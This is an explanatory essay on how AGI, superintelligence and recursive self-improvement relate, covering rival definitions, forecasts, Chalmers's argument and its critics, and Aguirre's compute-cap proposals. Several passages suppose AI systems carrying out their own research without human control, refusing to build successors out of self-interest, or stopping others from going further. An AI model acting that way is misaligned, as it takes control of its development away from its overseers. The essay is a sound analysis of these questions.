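# AGI and superintelligence: one path or two, and whether developers would stop at recursive self-improvement

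## What do AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI that does such work far better than any person. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. People disagree about how the three relate. Some see AGI and superintelligence as separate goals, so a company could build AGI without going on to build superintelligence. Others see them as stages of a single path, on which AI that does research takes development past AGI whether or not anyone has chosen to go further.

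The dispute became more urgent in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the models themselves were helping. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the public report, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Some readers took the report as a sign that runaway progress was about a year away, while others thought it left out too much to support any such conclusion. They disagree partly over facts and partly because people use each of the three terms for different things.

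### Rival definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as a book title. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history. Gubrud's definition set no upper limit on how far such systems could surpass the brain.

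The most familiar definition of AGI, which Legg and Goertzel made popular among computer scientists, is an AI system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Burnell and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, propose testing ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition. They would compare each AI system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half the sample in each, while one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost everyone. Both could be called "human-level", despite the large difference in ability.

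A second group of definitions is based on economic work. Under OpenAI's charter, an AI system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage of using a measure that exists outside the laboratory. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object in *Position: Levels of AGI* that some marks of intelligence have no clear price, and that a system able to do a job may never be deployed to do it, for legal or social reasons. They think a system that has the ability should count as AGI even if it is not deployed.

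Morris and colleagues propose levels instead of a single threshold. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill) and generality (how many kinds of non-physical task it can do that well). A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's performance standard on most cognitive tasks. Several older definitions describe different levels on this scale.

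| Level of general AI | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Definitions of AGI that fit this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg, Shanahan, Suleyman |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
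| Superhuman | Better than every human | None; this level is superintelligence |

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig (top row) argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss almost any subject and attempt almost any task in many languages. Murray Shanahan's definition calls for a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Mustafa Suleyman proposes a more commercial test, which is whether an AI given $100,000 could make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues regard the Competent level as the best catch-all for earlier uses of the term. That level is close to the usual meaning of "AGI", which is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work.

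The fourth approach borrows from the testing of human intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of a total score, and a score of 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its successor GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has learned from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. They also warn that the total can mislead, because an AI that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia.

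People who agree on what GPT-4 could do can still disagree on whether it was an AGI, depending on which of the four approaches they use. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count it as an AGI as of mid-2023. Morris and colleagues placed that year's ChatGPT at the Emerging level, competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other things, and judged that no general system had reached the next level. They put the bar in OpenAI's charter higher still. On the test battery, GPT-4 scored just over a quarter of the marks.

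In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) similarly tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the graded levels, the psychometric battery and François Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve some caution, and newer models might change a few of them. The definitions would still measure different quantities, so better test results alone will not bring them into agreement.

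### Superintelligence, and the range below it

Most later writers take their definition of superintelligence from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. AISafety.info, a project that writes introductory articles on AI safety, quotes his definition as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, so Morris and colleagues call it superhuman. But it is not a superintelligence by this definition, because it does only that one task.

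Other definitions use different thresholds. Morris and colleagues count a general system as a superintelligence if it outperforms all humans on a wide range of tasks, by any margin. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves the word for AI that outperforms humanity's collective expertise. A system slightly better than the best chemist at chemistry, the best lawyer at law, and so on would meet Morris and colleagues' definition. Bostrom's "greatly" would seem to exclude it. It would not qualify under Keep the Future Human's definition as long as a large team of specialists could still beat it.

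The range between a skilled human and something far beyond all humans is therefore large, and writers place AGI at various points along it. Keep the Future Human defines "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, a standard that no person meets. Someone using that definition will find the remaining step to superintelligence fairly short, while someone who thinks of AGI as matching the median skilled adult will find it long, even if they agree about what any given machine can do.

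No one knows how wide the gap between AGI and superintelligence is in practice. *Four Phases of AGI*, an essay that divides systems into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent, gives an argument that it is wide. Large companies and governments employ hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of people, so a system that can outcompete one person may be many orders of magnitude short of one that can outcompete a society. The same essay allows that the human-level band could be narrow, like the band of visible light in the electromagnetic spectrum. The headcount argument is also weaker because software can be copied. *Keep the Future Human* sets the bare minimum for superintelligence at a large number of AGIs that are each well above the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate well. If that is right, a developer could close some of the gap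 with more chips rather than a smarter model.

AISafety.info expects AI to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it is human-level at every task. If AGI has to match humans at every task, the first system to qualify may be far beyond human level at some of them, and could already be close to superintelligence in mathematics or programming. Under a looser definition that allows some weak abilities, AGI would arrive earlier and be further from superintelligence.

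### Weak and strong recursion

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" varies just as much. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, distinguished two meanings of the term in November 2026, after METR's report had caused widespread alarm.

In weak recursion, people use a technology as an important input to making more of it or improving it. Iron Age smiths used iron tools to work iron, railways carried the rails for new railways, and programmers write software with software. AI has been an input to AI research for years. Ball considers weak recursion powerful, and normal in the history of technology.

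Strong recursion would occur if a technology could plan and develop its successor on its own. Ball knows of no case so far. Humans do not qualify, since each generation passes on knowledge but does not design better brains for its children. The idea corresponds to what Hendrycks and colleagues call Recursive AI, an AI that carries out the whole cycle of AI research and development and produces markedly better systems without human input.

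Ball distinguishes weak from strong recursion by who sets the tasks. He suspects that human researchers mostly set them at Anthropic, within goals that managers have chosen, so he reads METR's finding as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. But the finding is about how fast models' scores rise on well-specified tests, and scores could rise quickly whether humans or models set the tasks. Finding out who sets them would require looking at how the research is done.

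The distinction between weak and strong recursion concerns human control, not speed. Ball thinks that even weak recursion could, over the coming year or so, bring a faster rise in capabilities than any so far, with greater risks in fields such as cryptography and chemistry. The distinction is also a matter of degree, at least at the edges. Suppose a company's AI proposes the experiments, runs them and drafts the next training plan, while a manager reads each plan for a few minutes and approves it. A person is formally in charge, but the arrangement has most of the features of strong recursion. Ball seems aware of this, since he wants humans to keep control in fact as well as in name.

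I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s for what might follow once machines can design better machines. An explosion requires each round of progress to come faster than the last, for many rounds, and either kind of recursion could occur without this. Whether recursion leads to an explosion depends on how much extra progress each unit of research produces as the easier ideas run out.

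### Milestones on the way to automated research

AI forecasters now mostly try to predict when narrower events will happen, rather than when AGI will arrive. The best-known set of these events comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. The group defines two of the events by a choice that a company would make.

The earliest milestone is the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The superhuman AI researcher comes later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Research requires judging which experiments are worth the computing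 time as well as writing code, so a company with an automated coder could still need its human scientists.

The group calls the level beyond these Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate all white-collar work. The last level is superintelligence, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These definitions avoid the dispute over what general intelligence is. A superhuman AI researcher might be useless as a barrister or a nurse's assistant and still meet the definition, because the milestone concerns one occupation. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would satisfy most definitions of AGI and exceed several of them. The weakness of the approach is that no company faces these choices in their pure form, and probably none ever will, so an observer has to guess what managers would prefer.

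On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much, and gave a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%. They said that they had written in haste and that their modelling might contain errors. METR's report was the largest single influence on the change. The main evidence for its estimate is not public, and any error in that estimate also affects the new dates.

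### Three senses of "one path"

The claim that AGI and superintelligence lie on one path can mean at least three things. Technical continuity is the claim that the methods that produce AGI would, with further work, produce superintelligence. Causal momentum is the claim that reaching AGI itself brings about superintelligence, chiefly because AGI can do AI research. Shared intention is the claim that the developers building AGI also intend to build superintelligence.

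Continuity can hold without momentum, meaning that AGI could be a step on the path to superintelligence without driving further progress toward it. Suppose that larger versions of the same design would lead to superintelligence, but that each step needs ten times the computing power of the one before. AI researchers might have plenty of good ideas and still wait years for factories and power stations to be built.

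The reverse is also possible. Current methods might stall near the level of the best humans, perhaps because they depend on examples of human work. But a developer with a million tireless AI researchers might close this technical gap within a year by finding a method that people had missed. AGI would then have led to superintelligence even though the two required different methods.

A developer's intention is independent of both. A company may raise money on the promise of superintelligence and never get there, if research becomes harder faster than AI can speed it up. Another may want only AGI, automate its research to get there sooner, and find that its systems have passed that target before its board has discussed what comes next. The second case can happen even if AGI doesn't come first. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before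 or after AGI. AISafety.info makes a similar point about "seed AI", a system with enough programming skill to start a process of self-improvement that might lead all the way to superintelligence. Such a system could be poor at most other things, so a developer that had resolved to stop at AGI could start that process before reaching its stopping point.

How much people's intentions matter depends on whether recursion is weak or strong. In weak recursion, people set the research goals, assign the chips and start each training run, so momentum affects what happens through their decisions, and they can in principle decide otherwise. The next model gets built under strong recursion unless somebody intervenes.

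## Why might AGI lead to superintelligence without a separate decision?

The oldest defence of technical continuity, the claim that the methods behind AGI would also lead to superintelligence, comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

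Good's argument doesn't require anyone to set out to build a superintelligence. A company that builds a machine for general intellectual work also gets one that can design machines. But Good starts from a machine that already far surpasses everyone, so his argument doesn't explain how AGI would reach that level. He also compares the machine with individual people, whereas large teams with expensive computers build AI models, so a system slightly better than the best engineer might still be a worse designer than the organisation that made it.

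### From human level to beyond it

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), divided the distance into steps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is AGI on a lenient definition. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

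1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

By "soon" he means within decades. Each premise also carries the qualifier "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, shortages and refusals to continue.

Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should eventually manage it too. A critic can reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or that the brain does something no machine can. Both replies deny that anyone will reach AGI, so they have little bearing on what happens after it.

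The second premise depends on how developers reach AGI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Some methods aren't extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction doesn't yield cleverer children. Emulating a human brain in software might produce AI, but past a certain point, making the emulation more faithful wouldn't make it smarter. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

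Today's leading AI systems are built with machine learning, and the effective compute behind them grows about tenfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report. The report multiplies three yearly trends: 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, 2.5 times as much spending on hardware, and algorithms that need a third of the computing for the same result. The product is 11.25, which it rounds down to ten. None of these trends depends on how a model compares with a person, so there is no obvious reason for them to stop when models reach human level.

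One objection is that rising inputs don't guarantee rising intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues accept that progress would be slow if each equal gain in capability required multiplying effective compute.

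That objection affects how fast AI would improve more than how far. Chess programs improved at a roughly steady rate, passed the world champion, and kept improving. To defeat the second premise, a critic needs a reason why progress would stop near human level in particular. Chalmers considers one such reason, that humans are already at or near the upper limit of intelligence, but finds it unlikely that evolution happened to reach the limit so recently.

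A more specific worry is that models which learn from human writing will level off near the best of it. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around a shortage of good data by training systems on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. This should work best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. It is harder to see how such training would produce a superhuman judge or diplomat, because nobody has an automatic test for a good verdict or treaty. Computers can check much of AI engineering, so the second premise is fairly secure for the skill that matters most to the next step.

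### The proportionality premise

Chalmers's third premise follows Good's argument. If people build a first AI+, a system somewhat more intelligent than they are, it can design a system somewhat better than any they could have designed, and that system can in turn design a better one. The sequence reaches superintelligence if each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising part of the argument to challenge.

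The outcome depends heavily on this proportionality. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation will be more than about 21% above the start. Chalmers notes that proportionality has to hold for only one kind of system, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

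His evidence for it is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, was enough to separate inventing the computer from inventing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that the example treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Thorstad is right, because one case from the 1930s and 1940s can't support a claim about dozens of generations of machines.

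Thorstad also argues for disproportion on the grounds that research tends to get harder as a field matures. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept improving its chips only by adding far more people and money. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would meet the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out whether humans or AIs are looking for them.

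Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. An AI may design a chip in an afternoon, but someone still has to build the factory and supply the power.

These points make a long run of proportional gains doubtful, though they don't rule it out. Discoveries could get harder while the supply of AI researchers grows even faster, in which case the outcome depends on the returns to research. Thorstad also disputes a narrower claim than technical continuity, the hypothesis that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously obstruct research that goes "a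 hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

### What software can do at equal skill

An AI with the same abilities as a skilled person would still have some advantages over that person. It takes decades to raise and educate another engineer, but a company can copy a trained model onto more chips in very little time. It can also run some copies at speeds that let them think faster than people do. And if one copy learns something useful, the company can in principle pass it on to all the others.

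The value of copying depends on how many copies the available chips can run. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models, excluding those it used for training and experiments. The rough calculation below keeps that number fixed and takes two other values from within Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-5. A token is the unit of text a model processes, usually a word or part of one.

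| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing available | 480,000 H100 equivalents, partly idle | About 10^25 operations a day |
| Computing per token | 500 billion operations | 20 trillion tokens a day |
| Tokens for eight hours of human work | 4 million | 5 million workers |

Epoch AI's central estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The main difficulty is deciding how many tokens match a day of human work. Epoch AI estimated about 240,000 tokens based on the speed of human thought, and 800,000 to 8 million based on how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that METR had timed people doing. An older method, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers.

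GPT-5 could not do everything a person does, so the 5 million figure would count full employees only if the model were an AGI. In that case, a company that used a tenth of its chips for AI research would have 500,000 researchers, compared with the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI estimates work at all the frontier developers combined. If algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, the company's full set of chips would support 15 million workers after one year. But Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems may need much more computing. If the first AGI used 100 times as much per task as GPT-5, the 5 million would fall to 50,000.

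The company could also run fewer AI workers at a higher speed. Ignoring some loss of efficiency, chips that support 5 million workers at human pace could support 100,000 at 50 times that pace, each doing a year of thinking in about a week. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* forecasts that a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at that speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing, assuming large gains in efficiency. Faster researchers would also spend more of their time waiting, because a training run that occupies a cluster for two months takes two months however fast the researchers think.

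Pooled learning is the least developed of the advantages. Epoch AI points out that millions of copies that learned on the job and shared what they learned would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. But GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so it had little lasting experience to share. Access to existing knowledge may also achieve little by itself. Thorstad notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, in reply to the idea that an AI could leap ahead by absorbing it.

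Genewein and colleagues informally describe a superintelligence as a system more capable than a large human organisation. Enough well-coordinated copies of an AGI might fit that description. Five million workers would be more than twice the staff of the world's largest employer. But size alone isn't enough to show that they would qualify, because copies of one model share the same blind spots, and some problems remain unsolved because none of the copies has the necessary idea. The advantages of software show how an AGI could do far more work than any person, but they don't show that it could do kinds of work that people can't.

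### Uneven skills

Another argument doesn't depend on self-improvement or large numbers of copies. According to AISafety.info, AI will probably be far ahead of people at some tasks before it catches up at others. Under a strict definition of AGI, a system qualifies only when its last weak skill reaches human level, and its other skills will have passed that level by then.

The scores in the next table are invented. A score of 100 means a system does as much good work in an hour as a skilled person, and 200 means twice as much.

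| Skill | At the start | If every skill improves fourfold | If only the weak skills improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling published facts | 400 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Writing software | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Proving theorems | 120 | 480 | 120 |
| Choosing which experiments to run | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Learning a new job | 25 | 100 | 100 |

The system at the start isn't an AGI by the strict definition, because it chooses experiments badly and learns new jobs slowly. Both later columns show the system when it has just become an AGI. If general improvements such as a larger model have raised every skill together, the new AGI is eight times as productive as a skilled programmer at writing software. If its developers have improved the weak skills separately, it is better than people at three skills and equal to them at the other two. The new AGI is somewhat superhuman in both cases, but how far it exceeds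 people depends on whether the same improvements raise all its skills.

Existing AI systems are already uneven in ability. Genewein and colleagues list results that AI had produced by 2026, at high cost, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and draft patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Few human teams could match that volume of work.

But a system with uneven skills isn't necessarily superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because its weakest skills may only match those of humans. Its strong skills can't always make up for the weak ones. For example, a researcher who writes code eight times faster than colleagues but chooses experiments no better than they do will produce more code but about the same number of good results.

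Because AI capabilities are uneven, a developer aiming for strict AGI would be likely to overshoot. There may never be a system that matches skilled humans in every area without surpassing them in some.

### Is there a ladder to climb?

The writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can have more of, although phrases such as "beyond human level" suggest it is. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly knows of no measure that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of thinking that differ from human thought but are not necessarily above it.

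Chalmers had already tried to restate his argument without a single scale of intelligence. The restated argument depends on an ability that improves the capacity to create systems with more of that ability. Programming is a plausible candidate, since better programmers may be able to build AI systems that program better still. The argument also requires that increasing this ability would increase others, such as scientific reasoning. Chalmers calls the possibility that it won't a correlation obstacle, and he leaves open how closely the abilities would rise together. Someone who accepts Kelly's view can therefore still expect programming to improve very quickly, while doubting that political judgement would improve with it.

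A machine that beat every person in every field would be superintelligent even if no one could combine its results into one number. Kelly thinks no such machine will exist, because engineering always involves trade-offs and a general-purpose design can't outperform specialised ones at everything. He compares AI with the machines of the industrial revolution, which collectively surpass human physical abilities, though no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

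Trade-offs are a reason to expect specialised systems to beat general ones of the same size and cost. They are a weaker reason to doubt that a general system can beat people, since people are also general-purpose and have brains of a fixed size. A developer can make a larger model, or give a general model specialised tools. Kelly also asks whether humans might already be at the maximum intelligence. His own examples count against that, at least for memory and arithmetic.

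Kelly's most durable objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The need for experiments limits what a superintelligence could quickly achieve, but doesn't prevent one from existing. It slows AI research less than biology because AI experiments run on computers, though they still take computing power and time.

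### How far the surviving premises reach

Chalmers's second premise holds up best against these objections. If machine learning produces AGI, further work along the same lines will probably produce something more capable than any individual human, at least in fields where computers can check results. Copying, speed and uneven skills all support that conclusion, and none relies on proportional gains from one generation to the next.

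The third premise is much less secure, because it requires gains to continue over many generations. Recent mathematical models don't remove the doubt. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that some of them measure the computational efficiency of AI rather than its intelligence. They describe a rapidly growing supply of labour at a given level of skill, which he calls a "labour explosion". Ord regards this as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency. Nobody has yet used such a model to show how much smarter the systems would become.

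Whether this amounts to superintelligence depends on the definition. The surviving premises make it likely that, some time after AGI, AI will meet Morris and colleagues' standard, under which any margin over all humans is enough. They don't establish superintelligence in Bostrom's more demanding sense, much less in Chalmers's, which requires AI to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to the recent philosophical criticism, reaches a similar conclusion. It rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety.

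### Motivational defeaters

Even a system somewhat beyond humans will follow AGI only if someone builds it. Chalmers covers this condition with the phrase "absent defeaters." A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent beings, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, meaning that those who could go further don't want to, or somebody stops them. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason an intelligence explosion wouldn't happen.

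Progress toward superintelligence could be stopped at any stage. As AGI approached, people might become unwilling to continue, or governments might use legal, financial or military means to stop them. Later, the AI systems themselves might decline to create successors, either because their designers had made them unwilling or because they concluded that more capable successors would be against their own interests. An AI+ might also be able to prevent anyone else from going further.

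A believer in the intelligence explosion can answer that one AI+ may be enough to cause it, even if all the others are reluctant, provided that system places great value on creating more capable ones. Chalmers accepts this only if that system comes first, because existing AI+ systems may be able to control a later one. Similarly, one developer's unwillingness stops only that developer, so the whole field would halt only if every capable developer were unwilling or someone could restrain the rest.

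Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, including whether the American government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. This was not a statement of policy, but it describes a motive for continuing that doesn't depend on wanting superintelligence.

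Chalmers's argument therefore still leaves room for human choice between AGI and superintelligence, because it assumes that whoever has the capacity to continue is also motivated to do so. If the technical premises hold, developers can continue by doing what they already do, such as training larger models, improving algorithms and buying more chips. Proposals to stop at AGI require a developer to interrupt that work deliberately. Otherwise, a company could go well beyond AGI through a series of ordinary product upgrades, without its managers having approved any of them as a step towards superintelligence.

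## Could developers build AGI and stop there?

Developers could stop at AGI if it gave them most of what they wanted from AI, and if they could choose not to make the effort of going further. There is a fair case for both conditions. Much of what people hope for from AI, such as new medicines, cheaper software and good tutoring, doesn't obviously require a machine far beyond every human expert. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could drive 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth if companies kept refining them and never trained anything bigger. Training a bigger model also takes enormous amounts of money and specialised hardware, so developers would have to do it deliberately.

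There is some precedent for abstaining from a feasible technology. Aguirre points out that militaries could probably have created armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers but chose not to. The example is weak because a cloned soldier would take eighteen years to grow up, so armies gave up little by declining. Aguirre also concedes that the world has a poor record of preventing major powers from developing what they strongly want.

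He also grants that AI at roughly human level might be manageable, since the world already more or less copes with many clever people who have their own plans. But he expects development to continue past that level because developers would compete with one another, users would fear falling behind, and AGI could improve itself. He thinks people could still halt development if just a few organisations controlled AGI and none of them felt pressed to race. He doubts those conditions will hold, so he would stop before full AGI.

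### Two properties out of three

Aguirre describes AGI as the combination of three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth, including the ability to learn new tasks) and intelligence (competence at whatever the system does). He counts intelligence as strong when it matches human experts. Full AGI has all three properties at or above the level of the best people. He classifies GPT-4 as general but lacking the other two, AlphaFold as intelligent but narrow and passive, and a self-driving car as autonomous but narrow.

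People can keep control of a system that lacks one of these properties. If it lacks autonomy, it can propose a plan, but a person has to carry it out. If it lacks generality, engineers can test it thoroughly on its one job, and it can do little outside that job. If it lacks intelligence, it may act freely on many matters, but people can notice its mistakes and outwit it. Aguirre calls systems that stay controllable "Tool AI". He thinks the combination of all three properties makes humans so effective and would let machines replace them altogether.

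Aguirre's rules generally depend on how many of the properties a system has, but he would regulate some systems more strictly than that number alone would require. For example, an AI with expert knowledge of virology could help someone make a pathogen even if it were narrow and passive. In the table below, a safety case is a documented argument that a system's risks stay under a set limit.

| Strong properties | Requirements for training | Requirements for deployment |
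|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| One | None | A safety case for some uses |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, with a permanent off-switch and other safeguards |
| Any number, above the compute caps | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the cap |

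These rules don't ban full AGI outright. Aguirre would make its developers liable for any harm it caused, even if they weren't at fault, and he hopes most would then hold off until they could show it was safe.

A system that is safe because it lacks autonomy may not stay safe, because autonomy is easy to add. A passive model only answers questions, but a short program can repeatedly ask it what to do next, carry out the answer and report the result. Aguirre acknowledges that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. He suggests training such models with little ability to plan ahead, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. His definition of strong autonomy also covers any system that someone could easily make autonomous. That closes the loophole in the definition, but it would move many capable general models into the strictest category and might leave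 few safe two-property systems.

### What the compute caps would allow

Aguirre would forbid some kinds of AI development as intrinsically dangerous, including systems that can improve themselves autonomously and systems built to deceive. His most precise prohibition is a cap on computation, which is easier to measure than autonomy or intelligence. Developers would have to report any model that used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) in training or ran at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. Nobody could exceed 10^27 FLOP in total or 10^20 per second. When Aguirre proposed the cap in March 2025, no existing model had needed 10^27 FLOP.

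Aguirre's caps cover all the computation that could have changed a given output, including training, data preparation, any larger model that helped to teach this one, and running the model. A developer therefore couldn't stay under the limit by training a small model and letting it think for a very long time, or by linking thousands of copies together. This addresses much of the worry that a model may become more capable after training.

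But the caps are high. A system at the speed cap would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations a day, close to the earlier estimate of 10^25 for all the chips OpenAI used to run its models. If the model were an AGI that used as much computation per task as GPT-5, that would support about 4 million workers. They could work on a single project for a little under four months before reaching the cap on total operations. A project of that size might already outperform a large human organisation, which is Genewein and colleagues' informal test of superintelligence.

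Two exemptions also leave room for AI research. The count restarts where a person has significantly changed an input, and it omits trial models that people have examined and discarded. A company could therefore run thousands of experiments to find a better training method, with AI doing most of the work, and count only the model it kept.

Better methods would then weaken the cap itself. If the computation needed for the same result keeps falling to a third each year, in four years a developer could do with about 10^25 FLOP what takes 10^27 now. Aguirre expects this. He would let an international agency lower the cap, and accepts that rules based on capability may eventually have to replace it. The caps would therefore delay more capable AI, but they wouldn't hold AI at a fixed level.

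### Research without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, argued that nobody would need a general agent. He proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task for a client. He called this model comprehensive AI services.

Translation is his main example. A translator might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, then stop. The company that sells the translator would improve it with separate development tools, so the translator wouldn't need to be able to change itself. A customer who wanted something new would go to another service that develops services.

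Drexler applies the same idea to AI research. Researchers propose designs, write code, run tests, compare results and monitor finished systems. If AI can eventually speed up every human task, it can eventually speed up every part of AI research that people still do. Each improvement provides better tools for the next round. The process is recursive, but it happens across a whole industry of tools and people, and no program has to rewrite itself. Drexler thinks a self-modifying general agent would be harder to build than these tools and would offer nothing that they couldn't.

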